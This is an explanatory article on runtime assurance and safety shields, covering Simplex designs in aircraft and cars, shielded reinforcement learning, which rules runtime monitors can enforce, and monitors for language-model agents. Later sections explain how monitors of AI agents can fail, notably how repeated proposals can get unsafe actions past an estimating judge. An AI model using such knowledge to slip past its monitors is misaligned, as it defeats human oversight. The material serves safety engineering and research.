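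A test of Black-Box Simplex used simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a large circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for drones, designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, well below the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a separation limit of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft farther apart than necessary, at least 5,342 feet, while Black-Box Simplex allowed 1,600 feet and let them fly much straighter. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

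Half a foot is a thin margin, and the F-16 tests assumed that the simulation predicted every movement exactly. In a test with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for sensor errors and disturbances, and the check still took only about two milliseconds. But the robots' equations of motion were much simpler than the aircraft's.

Computing speed may be the harder limit. On a laptop, the F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor simulated all 15 in turn, it would run less than four times faster than real time. In the two seconds between decisions, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Running the simulations in parallel would help. If the check didn't finish in time, the aircraft would stay safe, but they would follow old plans and might circle instead of reaching their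 destinations.

### Using learned perception in the safety core

Engineers still build on the original pattern. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, relies on switching to a verified fallback when using a learned controller is no longer justified. But a simple safety core can classify safe situations as dangerous and so intervene too often.

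Perception Simplex, a design for self-driving cars, has a safety core that finds obstacles from laser measurements. It uses a geometric method that is guaranteed to detect anything taller than a certain height, which increases with distance. If the car's neural network misses an obstacle, the safety core brings the car to a full stop. But the safety core has no information about lanes, so a vehicle parked in the next lane can also make the car stop.

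In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues (2026) let the safety core use the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries, although safety standards normally forbid this. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away. They report that this improves performance, but they tested it only in simulation, with parked obstacles and no traffic. Their guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move towards the car.

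They justify this by arguing that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, since it may drift into oncoming traffic. They prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the lane estimate is correct. If the lane estimate is wrong and an obstacle is missed, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident 20% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle does so 50% of the time, and a lane error makes the safety core fail half the time. By their formulas, the accident probability when both errors occur is 20% with Perception Simplex, 40% with the new design and 60% with no safety core.

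How much this matters depends on how often both errors happen together. Bansal and colleagues call lane detection and obstacle detection independent because neither uses the other's output, but their failures can still be correlated. In their test system, one neural network does both using the same camera and laser data, so glare or heavy rain could plausibly make both fail at once. Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately, and their programs still failed on the same inputs.

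### Auto GCAS and the cost of false alarms

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious student pilot in 2016, is an implicit Simplex design with the pilot as the unverified controller. Its fallback is a single manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system continually predicts the path of this manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system starts the manoeuvre and ends it as soon as the aircraft is clear.

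Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. For example, it must not act during landing or refuelling in the air. It must also stay inactive if a system it depends on has failed, because with false navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the whole system off.

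Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to pilots' acceptance of Auto GCAS. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic pull-up would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Pilots who need to fly very low can choose a mode with smaller safety margins and less protection.

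Auto GCAS therefore doesn't always keep an F-16 in its safe set, and the induction doesn't cover an aircraft whose pilot has switched the system off. A stricter system would have a stronger theoretical guarantee but might protect fewer pilots. The right balance depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 with a lift, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm does almost no harm.

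Runtime assurance is also harder when an aircraft must avoid several dangers, such as the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace, because each may call for a different manoeuvre. Engineers can design one system that considers all the dangers together, so that it never avoids another aircraft by flying into a hill, but this takes more time and money. Or they can build a separate monitor and fallback for each danger and have the aircraft respond to the most urgent one first. The separate parts are easier to verify and upgrade, but the aircraft may enter forbidden airspace while climbing to avoid a hill.

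Multiple fallbacks also appear in ASTM F3269, ASTM's first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. Its original version used the Simplex architecture, and Hobbs and colleagues describe it as progress towards certifying controllers that engineers can't verify by traditional methods. A second version allowed for filters that adjust commands instead of switching between controllers.

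## How do safety shields work in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Researchers usually model the surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability P(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action.

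Trial and error conflicts with safety because an agent normally learns that an action is dangerous by taking it. A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions, both during and after training. It does the same job as the Simplex monitor, but without needing a hand-designed fallback. An algorithm uses a written safety rule and a model of the agent's environment to work out which actions are safe in each state.

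### Computing a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and up to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or not. The tank must never overflow or run dry. After each change the valve has to keep its setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The agent controls the valve and has to learn how to save energy. The shield for the tank is computed as follows:

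1. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. For example, G(level < 100) means that the level is below 100 at every moment.
2. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that follows events second by second and enters an error state as soon as something breaks the rule. The automaton also keeps track of how long ago the valve moved.
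3. Engineers write an abstract model of the tank. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second, and with the valve closed it falls by 0 to 1. The model needs no probabilities and leaves out the heater.
4. An algorithm combines the automaton and the model into a game between the agent and its environment. The environment can make any change that the model permits, and the agent loses if the automaton ever enters the error state.
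5. The algorithm solves the game. It starts with all the positions that contain no error, removes those from which the environment can force the agent out of the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining positions are the winning states.
6. The shield permits an action only if it leads to a winning state.

The tank's game has 602 positions. The resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, enough to raise the level from 94 to 100. It also doesn't let the agent close the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve is allowed to open again.

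The winning states are the shield's safe set, and the induction from the Simplex architecture applies to them too. This safe set is as large as the model allows because the algorithm considers every way the agent could behave, not just one fallback manoeuvre. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield never blocks more than it has to. If it blocks an action, then in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk of breaking the rule, and no later behaviour could remove that risk.

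The guarantee fails if the model is wrong, as with the car on the wet road. For example, if the pump delivered 3 litres a second, a tank holding 93 litres could overflow.

### Limiting choices or correcting them

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions, and the agent picks one of them. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

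Pranger and Könighofer point out in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that preemptive shields need a learning algorithm that can exclude actions. Post-posed shields work with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. However, they can distort learning, because when the shield replaces the agent's chosen action, the reward comes from the replacement.

The designer has to decide how to score an action that the shield replaced. The agent can receive either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. If it receives the reward, it has no reason to avoid proposing unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions by preference. The shield carries out the first safe one, and the agent can learn about all the rejected ones in the same step.

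Shielding doesn't stop a learning algorithm from converging. The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs converges on this one too. The argument requires that the agent can observe the shield's state, such as the time since the valve last moved, and that the shield chooses replacement actions by a fixed rule.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated car learning to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one. For the water tank, agents with and without shields both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the agent's performance. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that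 ranked three actions and received no penalties for blocked ones found the best route.

Pranger and Könighofer tested preemptive shields on two small maps. On the first map, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training, while the shielded agents rarely did. On the second, the agent had to get past a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent soon reached its goal consistently, and the unshielded one never learned to avoid being caught.

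These conditions favour a shield, because the model of each map matched the simulation exactly. Pranger and Könighofer see writing the model as the main remaining obstacle to using shields elsewhere, and their software can so far handle only small state spaces.

### Allowing small risks

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On an icy road, that might rule out driving at all. Probabilistic shields allow some risk. For each action, they use the probability of avoiding a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. A relative shield allows an action if this probability is at least d times that of the safest action, where d is between 0 and 1.

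Suppose three actions have safety values of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.80, and d is 0.95. The cut-off is d times the highest value, or about 0.94, so the shield allows the first two actions and blocks the third. The action with the highest value always passes, so at least one action is always available.

Published versions can be stricter than this. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) applies the factor to the risk of a violation instead of the safety. An action passes if 0.95 times its risk is no more than the lowest risk available. The three risks in the example are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20, so the limit is about 0.0105 and the shield blocks the second action as well as the third. If the safest action carries no risk, this version blocks every action that carries any risk.

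Computing these values for every state in advance can take hours. Könighofer and colleagues instead compute them while the agent is on its way to its next decision, and look only a limited number of steps ahead. In a two-player version of Snake, where the agent chooses a direction at each crossing, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. The limit is also useful mathematically, because over unlimited time the probability of a violation is often one whatever the agent does. But a shield that looks 17 steps ahead can let the agent into a position where every action becomes dangerous on the 18th step.

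A more basic weakness is that the rule is applied to each decision separately. With d = 0.95, each choice can give up 5% of the safety that was still attainable. After 20 choices, the rule alone guarantees 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the best attainable safety, and after 100 choices less than 1%. To keep 95% over 20 choices, d would have to be about 0.9974, and the shield would then block the action with a safety of 0.98.

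Pranger and Könighofer use a fixed limit on each action's risk, which has the same weakness. Twenty actions that each add a 1% risk give a total risk of about 18%. An agent may well do better than these figures, but that would be due to its policy, not the shield.

### Limiting the total risk

Engineers usually want to limit the risk of a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always limit this risk without sometimes blocking a policy that was safe enough.

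Their proof uses an example in which chance sends the agent into a left or a right room with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the engineers accept a 50% risk of death. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room, left or right, is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in death. The shield has information only about the room the agent has entered. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, it isn't safe, but if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. The problem disappears when the accepted risk is zero, which is why Alshiekh and colleagues' shield can be both safe and as permissive as possible.

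Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that are always safe and allow as much as they can. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then checks choices the agent has proposed, either from old logs or after each new run, and adds a choice if the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow is still within the limit. In the example, it might allow the fatal action in the left room and from then on block it in the right one.

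The shield must not allow new actions until a run ends. If it updated during the run, it would calculate that allowing the fatal action in the agent's current room kept the total risk at 50%, whichever room that was. It would therefore allow the action in either room, and the agent would die every time even though each update passed the safety check.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in several small simulations. In one, a delivery drone whose policy ignored safety had a 24% probability of crashing, above the 20% limit. The relative shield in this test added a fixed margin to the lowest risk instead of multiplying it.

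| Shield | Probability of a crash | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No risk accepted | 0% | 21% |
| Relative | 24% | 100% |
| Safe, updated after each run | 16% | 54% |
| Safe, built from logs | 20% | 66% |

The relative shield had no effect here. On a larger map, it stayed within the same limit and allowed 92% of choices, compared with about 74% for the safe shields, but its rule did not guarantee that result. The safe shields need more memory and a lot of recorded behaviour, and they assume that the engineers know the MDP exactly.

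In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) get around the impossibility by having the agent commit in advance to limits on its future risk. The agent starts with a violation budget, the total probability of a violation that the engineers accept. With each action, it also assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield accepts the action only if the average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, is no more than the current budget. Each state's budget must be at least the lowest risk attainable from that state.

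In the example with two rooms, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but it can't assign 1 to both, because the average would be 1. This lets the shield accept either of the two permissible policies and still rule out the fatal combination. This ability doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' proof, which covers shields that have access only to the agent's past and present choices. However, the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act.

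### Uncertain models

All these guarantees depend on the model, and its probabilities are often estimates from data. If an action caused no accident in 100 trials, the standard 95% confidence interval for its risk still extends up to about 3.6%. A shield that used the observed rate of zero could allow the action far too often.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore give the shield a range for each probability and have it use the worst values in those ranges. With enough data, the ranges narrow and the shield blocks fewer actions. In their tests on three simulated tasks, including versions of Pac-Man, these robust shields met the required safety level. Shields built on single estimates frequently missed it when data were limited, although agents using them often earned good rewards.

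The tests measured safety on only 15 runs at a time, with three random seeds, so the proof is better evidence than the measurements. The method also needs a simulator where every action can be tried in every state beforehand. In one version of Pac-Man, when there were too few samples, the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the target. No number of trials can show that an event is impossible, so the engineers must already know which events can happen, or a minimum probability for any event that can.

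A shield can also adapt to new data without a new proof if engineers prove its rule for every value of an unknown quantity. The car's stopping-distance formula, for example, holds for any braking rate. If the designers know only that the brakes achieve at least 4 m/s², the shield must keep 50 metres free at 20 m/s. If measurements later show at least 4.8 m/s², about 42 metres are enough. The guarantee then depends on the measurements, which may no longer hold if the car reaches ice. Heck and colleagues mention several recent systems that adapt a safety model to observed data. They say that combining these systems with their own shields would give provable safety only if the model's accuracy were also formally guaranteed.

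*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that starts with no model and builds one during training from the agent's own experience. It treats situations as equivalent if what followed them was similar for long enough, so it can block an action that the agent has never tried in exactly that situation. It allows actions about which it has no evidence, because otherwise the agent could hardly explore. Waga and colleagues report that the shield significantly reduced harmful events during training. It can't prevent them all, because it can learn what leads to accidents only after some have happened. The method is useful for training in a simulator or on robust equipment, but it offers no guarantee of the kind that a verified safety core provides.

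Sometimes the model is accurate but the agent can't fully observe the state. The shield then has to consider every state that fits the observations so far, and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. If the gauge on the water tank could be off by up to 2 litres, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve at readings above 91 instead of 93, unless earlier readings had narrowed the range of possible levels. Less precise sensors leave the agent with fewer permitted actions, and if they are poor enough, there may be no action that is safe in every possible state.

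### Removing the shield after training

It would be convenient if a shield were needed only during training, like stabilisers on a child's bicycle. But an agent that never experiences a crash may not learn to avoid one. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with the Snake game, using an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks by cutting off its opponent. They trained it with and without a shield. In two further versions, the agent also received a penalty for each action that the shield blocked. The strict version blocked actions with a risk above 1%, and the lenient one those with a risk above 50%. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

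| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With a shield, all four agents did about equally well and never lost because of a collision. Without a shield, the agent that had also trained without one did best. Penalties recovered less than half of the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this may be because the agent received penalties for actions that could lead to a collision several moves later, which are harder to learn from than an actual crash.

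Penalties worked better in Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex experiments, but the rover's network had already trained without a monitor, and the rover faced fixed obstacles instead of a moving opponent. So penalties can teach an agent to avoid danger in some settings, but engineers would have to test them on each new task.

Alshiekh and colleagues likewise conclude that a post-posed shield has to remain active after training, even if the agent receives penalties. If the shield fails, an agent trained with it may be more dangerous than one that never had a shield, so engineers can't count the trained policy as an independent second line of defence.

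## Which requirements can a runtime monitor enforce?

Most of the safety rules so far have been prohibitions: the car must not hit the wall, and the tank must not overflow. But people also want systems to do things, such as answering requests, and to keep secrets. A monitor can enforce some of these requirements and not others, depending on what it can observe and what it can do when it intervenes. Three rules for a program that handles messages show the differences:

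- Never send a message after reading the secret file.
- Answer every request eventually.
- Answer every request within five seconds.

### Safety and liveness

An execution is one complete run of a program, written as the sequence of states the program passes through. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every execution as infinite by repeating the final state forever if the program stops. A property is the set of executions that meet some requirement. A program has the property if all its possible executions are in the set.

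A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning α such that

αβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

Each violation therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterward can repair it. For example, the program permanently breaks the rule once it has read the secret file and sent a message.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β such that

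αβ ∈ P.

No finite record can prove that a program has broken the rule that every request must eventually be answered. Even if a thousand requests have gone unanswered for a year, the program could still answer them all tomorrow.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, a sorting program should never return a wrong list (safety) and should eventually return a list (liveness). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property S and a liveness property L. They use topology, but a more elementary argument also works. Let S be the set of executions in which every finite beginning has some continuation in P, and let L contain every execution in P and every execution outside S.

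1. S is a safety property. An execution outside S has a beginning with no continuation in P, and every other execution with that beginning is outside S for the same reason.
2. L is a liveness property. If a finite sequence has a continuation in P, the result is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S, so they are in L too.
3. The intersection of S and L is P. Everything in P is in both sets, and an execution in L that is not in P must be outside S.

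A monitor can detect violations of S, the safety part of P, because each violation appears after finitely many steps. If P is a pure liveness property, S contains every execution, so a monitor has nothing to detect.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considers a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it before a forbidden one. The monitor has information about the steps so far, but not about the program's future or about what it would have done in other runs. Schneider concludes that such a monitor can enforce a requirement only if it meets three conditions:

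1. The requirement applies to each execution separately.
2. If a finite execution is unacceptable, so are all its continuations. The monitor can't allow a violation in the hope that the program will make up for it later, because the program might stop first.
3. Every unacceptable execution becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps, since the monitor has to intervene at some point.

Only safety properties meet all three, so a monitor that only watches and halts can enforce nothing else.

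The rule about the secret file paraphrases Schneider's own example. The monitor needs only two states, so one bit of memory is enough however long the program runs. It starts in a state that permits everything and moves to the second state when the program reads the file. In the second state, the monitor halts the program if the program tries to send a message. The difficult part is defining "send". Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the definition has to include them all.

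Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider point out in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) that deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever take a forbidden step is equivalent to the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. This kind of monitor doesn't have to decide in advance, because it waits until the program is about to take the step.

Such a monitor cannot enforce the rule about answering eventually. It never has grounds to halt the program, and halting it would only leave the waiting requests unanswered. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) gives an example of this kind of failure, in which language-model agents were asked to calculate an average profit from a file. One agent found the correct figure early on, then repeated the same calculation until it reached its limit of ten turns, without doing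 anything forbidden at any step.

Yu and colleagues detect such loops by looking for three identical tool calls in a row. "Never make the same call three times in a row" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it, but it only approximates a ban on such loops. It would stop an agent that sensibly checks every minute whether a file has arrived, and miss one that alternates between two useless calls. The study used only four tasks and older models such as GPT-4o, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is now.

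### Deadlines and events that a monitor can't prevent

Adding a deadline, such as five seconds, turns the liveness property into a safety property. Once a request has waited longer than that, the program has broken the rule and can't undo the violation. But Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce a deadline by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, halting would work, since a halted program takes no more steps.

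To enforce the five-second rule, the safety core needs a fallback that can answer requests itself. Suppose the fallback takes up to 1.2 seconds per answer and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The fallback must start within 3.8 seconds of the request arriving. The monitor should hand over at any check where an unanswered request is more than 3.7 seconds old, because the next check could be too late. This is the same calculation as for the car and the wall, with time in place of distance.

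If three requests arrive together and the fallback answers them one at a time, it needs 3.6 seconds, so the monitor must hand them over once they are more than 1.3 seconds old. Five simultaneous requests would take six seconds, and no switching rule could get the last one answered in time. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on how many requests can arrive at once.

Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory to cover such cases. They distinguish between events that a monitor can prevent and events it can only observe, such as the passing of time or the arrival of a request. If an event it can only observe could complete a violation, the monitor has to act before that event, as the water tank's shield does.

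Hamlen and colleagues note that a monitor may also be unable to enforce a safety property because its intervention may itself break the rule. A monitor that can only halt programs, for example, can't enforce "never halt", even though this is a safety property. In a Simplex system, the fallback must therefore obey the rule too.

The other reason is that a monitor may detect a violation too late to prevent it. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. A program announces that it has finished, and the service lends the resource to another program. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor can detect the violation but can't prevent the clash. To prevent it, the monitor would have had to reject the announcement, which would have required predicting whether the program would ever use the resource again. That is undecidable in general.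 Hamlen and colleagues therefore treat Schneider's conditions as an upper limit on what monitors can enforce, not an exact description.

### Monitors that hold back or insert actions

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They require it to be sound, meaning that the actions it outputs always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change an execution that already obeys the rule. Transparency rules out monitors that block everything.

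*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), which applies this theory to language-model agents, uses the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this rule even though it is not a safety property. When the program makes a payment, the monitor holds it back but lets the program continue as if the payment had gone through. The monitor releases the payment and the confirmation together once the program issues the confirmation, so a payment that is never confirmed never leaves the system. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

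Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce infinite renewal properties, as long as an algorithm can check any finite execution and doing nothing is acceptable. An infinite execution satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The payment rule qualifies if payments and confirmations alternate, because each confirmation completes a valid beginning and lets the monitor release what it has held back. All safety properties and some liveness properties qualify.

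A runtime monitor cannot enforce the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program could open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes every file, but at least one is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release the actions it is holding back.

Holding actions back also works only while nobody outside the system needs to respond to them. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to have sent an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. Ray proves that a monitor can't enforce the payment rule if it must decide on each action before an irreversible effect occurs. The confirmation may never come if the monitor allows the payment, but blocking it interferes with programs that would have confirmed.

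The same difficulty applies to the requirement that every request eventually be answered. Requests come from outside, so the monitor can't hold them back. It could insert its own answer, but it would have to choose when, which amounts to setting a deadline.

### Secrecy and program rewriting

Some requirements apply to sets of executions rather than to single ones. For example, if a program prints 0, the output alone doesn't show whether it has leaked a secret, because that depends on what the program would have printed if the secret had been different. Clarkson and Schneider later named these requirements hyperproperties.

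A monitor meant to prevent a leak can cause one. Suppose a program stores a secret bit and prints a random bit, so its output reveals nothing about the secret. If a monitor halts the program whenever the random bit equals the secret, any bit the program prints is the opposite of the secret, and anyone who knows how the monitor works can deduce it. This can't happen with a safety property, because ruling out some executions doesn't make the others less acceptable.

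When a requirement is not a safety property, a monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that is. For example, the rule "never send a message after reading the secret file" prevents leaks by message, as long as the program can learn the secret only by reading the file. But it also stops a program from reading the file and then sending an unrelated message.

Program rewriting can sometimes be less restrictive than monitoring. Hamlen and colleagues describe a folder that contains a file whose existence must stay secret. Untrusted programs may list the folder, but they must behave as they would if the file were not there. A monitor would have to decide whether a program behaves the same way with and without the file, which no algorithm can do for all programs. Running a second copy without the file wouldn't solve this, because the two copies might reach the same result by different routes,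 and the monitor could wait indefinitely for them to match.

A rewriter instead changes the program before it runs, so that any listing of the folder leaves out the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. The rewriter doesn't need to determine which kind each program is. Rewriting has limits too. For example, no rewriter can ensure that every program halts on at least one input while preserving the behaviour of programs that already do.

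### Rules for language-model agents

Recent monitors for language-model agents mostly enforce safety properties. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces them for skills, which are packages of instructions for an agent. Some of its rules allow an action only after a particular check, and others allow a product's release only after the agent has met some obligation. *ProbGuard* (2025) handles rules with a limited response time by defining a violation state that the agent must never reach, as with the five-second deadline. It estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe and raises an alert when this falls too low.

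Ray proves that a monitor of this kind can enforce exactly those safety properties for which its memory can distinguish acceptable action sequences from unacceptable ones. The result assumes that it gets correct answers to any questions its rules depend on. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules:

- It must not send personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
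- It must not pay any recipient more than a fixed amount per day.
- It must send nothing after the user withdraws access.

The payment limit needs a running total for each recipient and day, and the rule about access needs one bit. A program can check both exactly. But whether an email contains personal data depends on its meaning, so checking this usually requires another model as a judge, and that model makes mistakes. As with probabilistic shields, small risks add up over many actions.

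A stricter judge misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless actions. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions, 35 of which were violations. When Ray calibrated the judges to miss at most 5% of violations, all of them blocked every instruction. Each calibration used only about half of the 35 violations, which is too few because the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% limit, even for a perfect judge. With a 10% limit, a judge based on the small model Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions, probably in part because of the small sample. The instructions also lacked the context that a judge would have in use, so better data could give a very different result.

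Even exact rules can be hard to analyse. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go up and down, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. Rules such as spending limits avoid this problem because their counters only increase and each counter is compared only with a fixed limit.

### Why goals escape monitors

"Pursue the user's interest" is not a condition on finite sequences of actions. Suppose an agent sells some of the user's shares at a loss. Whether this was in the user's interest depends on facts that the record of actions may not contain, such as whether the user needed cash or wanted a lower tax bill. Later events can also turn an apparent mistake into a good decision, so a monitor may never be able to establish a violation. And judging the sale usually means comparing it with the agent's alternatives, which a single execution doesn't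 show.

Someone therefore has to supply a rule the monitor can check instead, such as "never sell more than £1,000 of shares a day without approval". Such rules can be simple. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses short Python conditions that check a tool's inputs and the current state of a database. In the case it describes, blocking forbidden actions also helped the agent complete its tasks, because those actions would have silently corrupted the data. But a substitute rule can be too loose or too strict. The limit on share sales would allow a foolish sale of £900 and delay a sensible one of £1,100.

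The 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds a similar gap between checking individual actions and making a whole task safe, and reports that no current system closes it reliably at scale. It finds that runtime monitors best combine practicality with demonstrated improvement, but that their guarantees cover only one or a few steps.

Prohibitions don't require an agent to achieve a goal, however many are added. Alpern and Schneider show that the intersection of safety properties is itself a safety property, and an agent that does nothing obeys every spending limit and every ban on sending messages. A deadline such as "file the user's tax return by 31 January" is also a safety property, but an idle agent would violate it. To enforce that deadline, the safety core would need a fallback that could prepare the tax return itself.

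## When does the guarantee survive a change of the untrusted component?

The proofs for the sorter, the braking car and the water tank don't depend on how the untrusted component works, so engineers should be able to retrain or replace it without redoing the proofs. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is true. Their preprint, labelled "Draft v0.5", contains short proofs and no experiments. They call the untrusted component the generator because it generates proposals, which a monitor accepts or rejects. They also show that one common way of checking proposals doesn't give the guarantee.

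### Repeated proposals

Suppose a monitor tests each proposed action and wrongly admits 5% of the unsafe ones. If the component makes one unsafe proposal and the fallback takes over after a refusal, the risk is 5%. But many planners simply try again. If every proposal is unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

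This is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. The planner doesn't have to be trying to defeat the monitor.

The risk depends on how much the monitor's errors overlap. If the monitor errs on every proposal whenever it errs on one, retrying adds nothing and the risk stays at 5%. If no two errors happen on the same occasion, the risk is 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. The overlap also depends on the untrusted component, so a new version that varies its proposals more could raise the risk considerably, even if the monitor is unchanged.

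This problem affects monitors that estimate, such as a learned judge or a simulation that samples a few possible futures. The car's monitor doesn't have it as long as its measurements are exact, because it calculates the same correct answer however many times the controller queries it.

### Certifying the allowed actions first

Wan and colleagues address this by having the monitor calculate a set of allowed actions before it receives a proposal. The component can then propose any number of actions, but it can get an unsafe one accepted only if the set contains it.

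When the car is 42.5 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s, the set contains every acceleration up to about 1.2 m/s². Sensor error shrinks the set, as it did with the water tank's imprecise gauge. If the measured distance could be off by 0.3 metres, the limit falls to about 0.5 m/s². The calculation involves no chance, so the set can be wrong only if the true distance lies outside the assumed range or the model is wrong.

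Let ᾱₜ be a limit on the probability that the set at step t contains any unsafe action, and let η be the design-time risk, meaning the probability that the safety argument for the model and the fallback fails. Wan and colleagues prove that, for every generator,

P(violation) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

If no set contains an unsafe action and the design-time argument holds, then at every step the system takes either a safe action or a fallback that starts from a state it can handle. A violation therefore requires at least one failure, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. The guarantee holds even if the untrusted component changes during a run or is malicious, provided the component can't bypass the monitor and the risk limits hold whatever it does.

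The sum can still be large. At ten steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, so a risk of one in a million per step gives a bound of 0.036 + η. To reduce the sum to one in a billion per hour, each step's risk would have to be about 3 in 100 trillion. Engineers can get a tighter bound if they can show that the distance stays within its estimated range for the whole hour, except with probability Γ. If the monitor also calculates its sets deterministically, the bound is Γ + η, however many steps there are.

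That range has to cover all the measurements together. Wan and colleagues point out that if 13 independent quantities each have a 95% range, all 13 lie within their ranges only 51% of the time.

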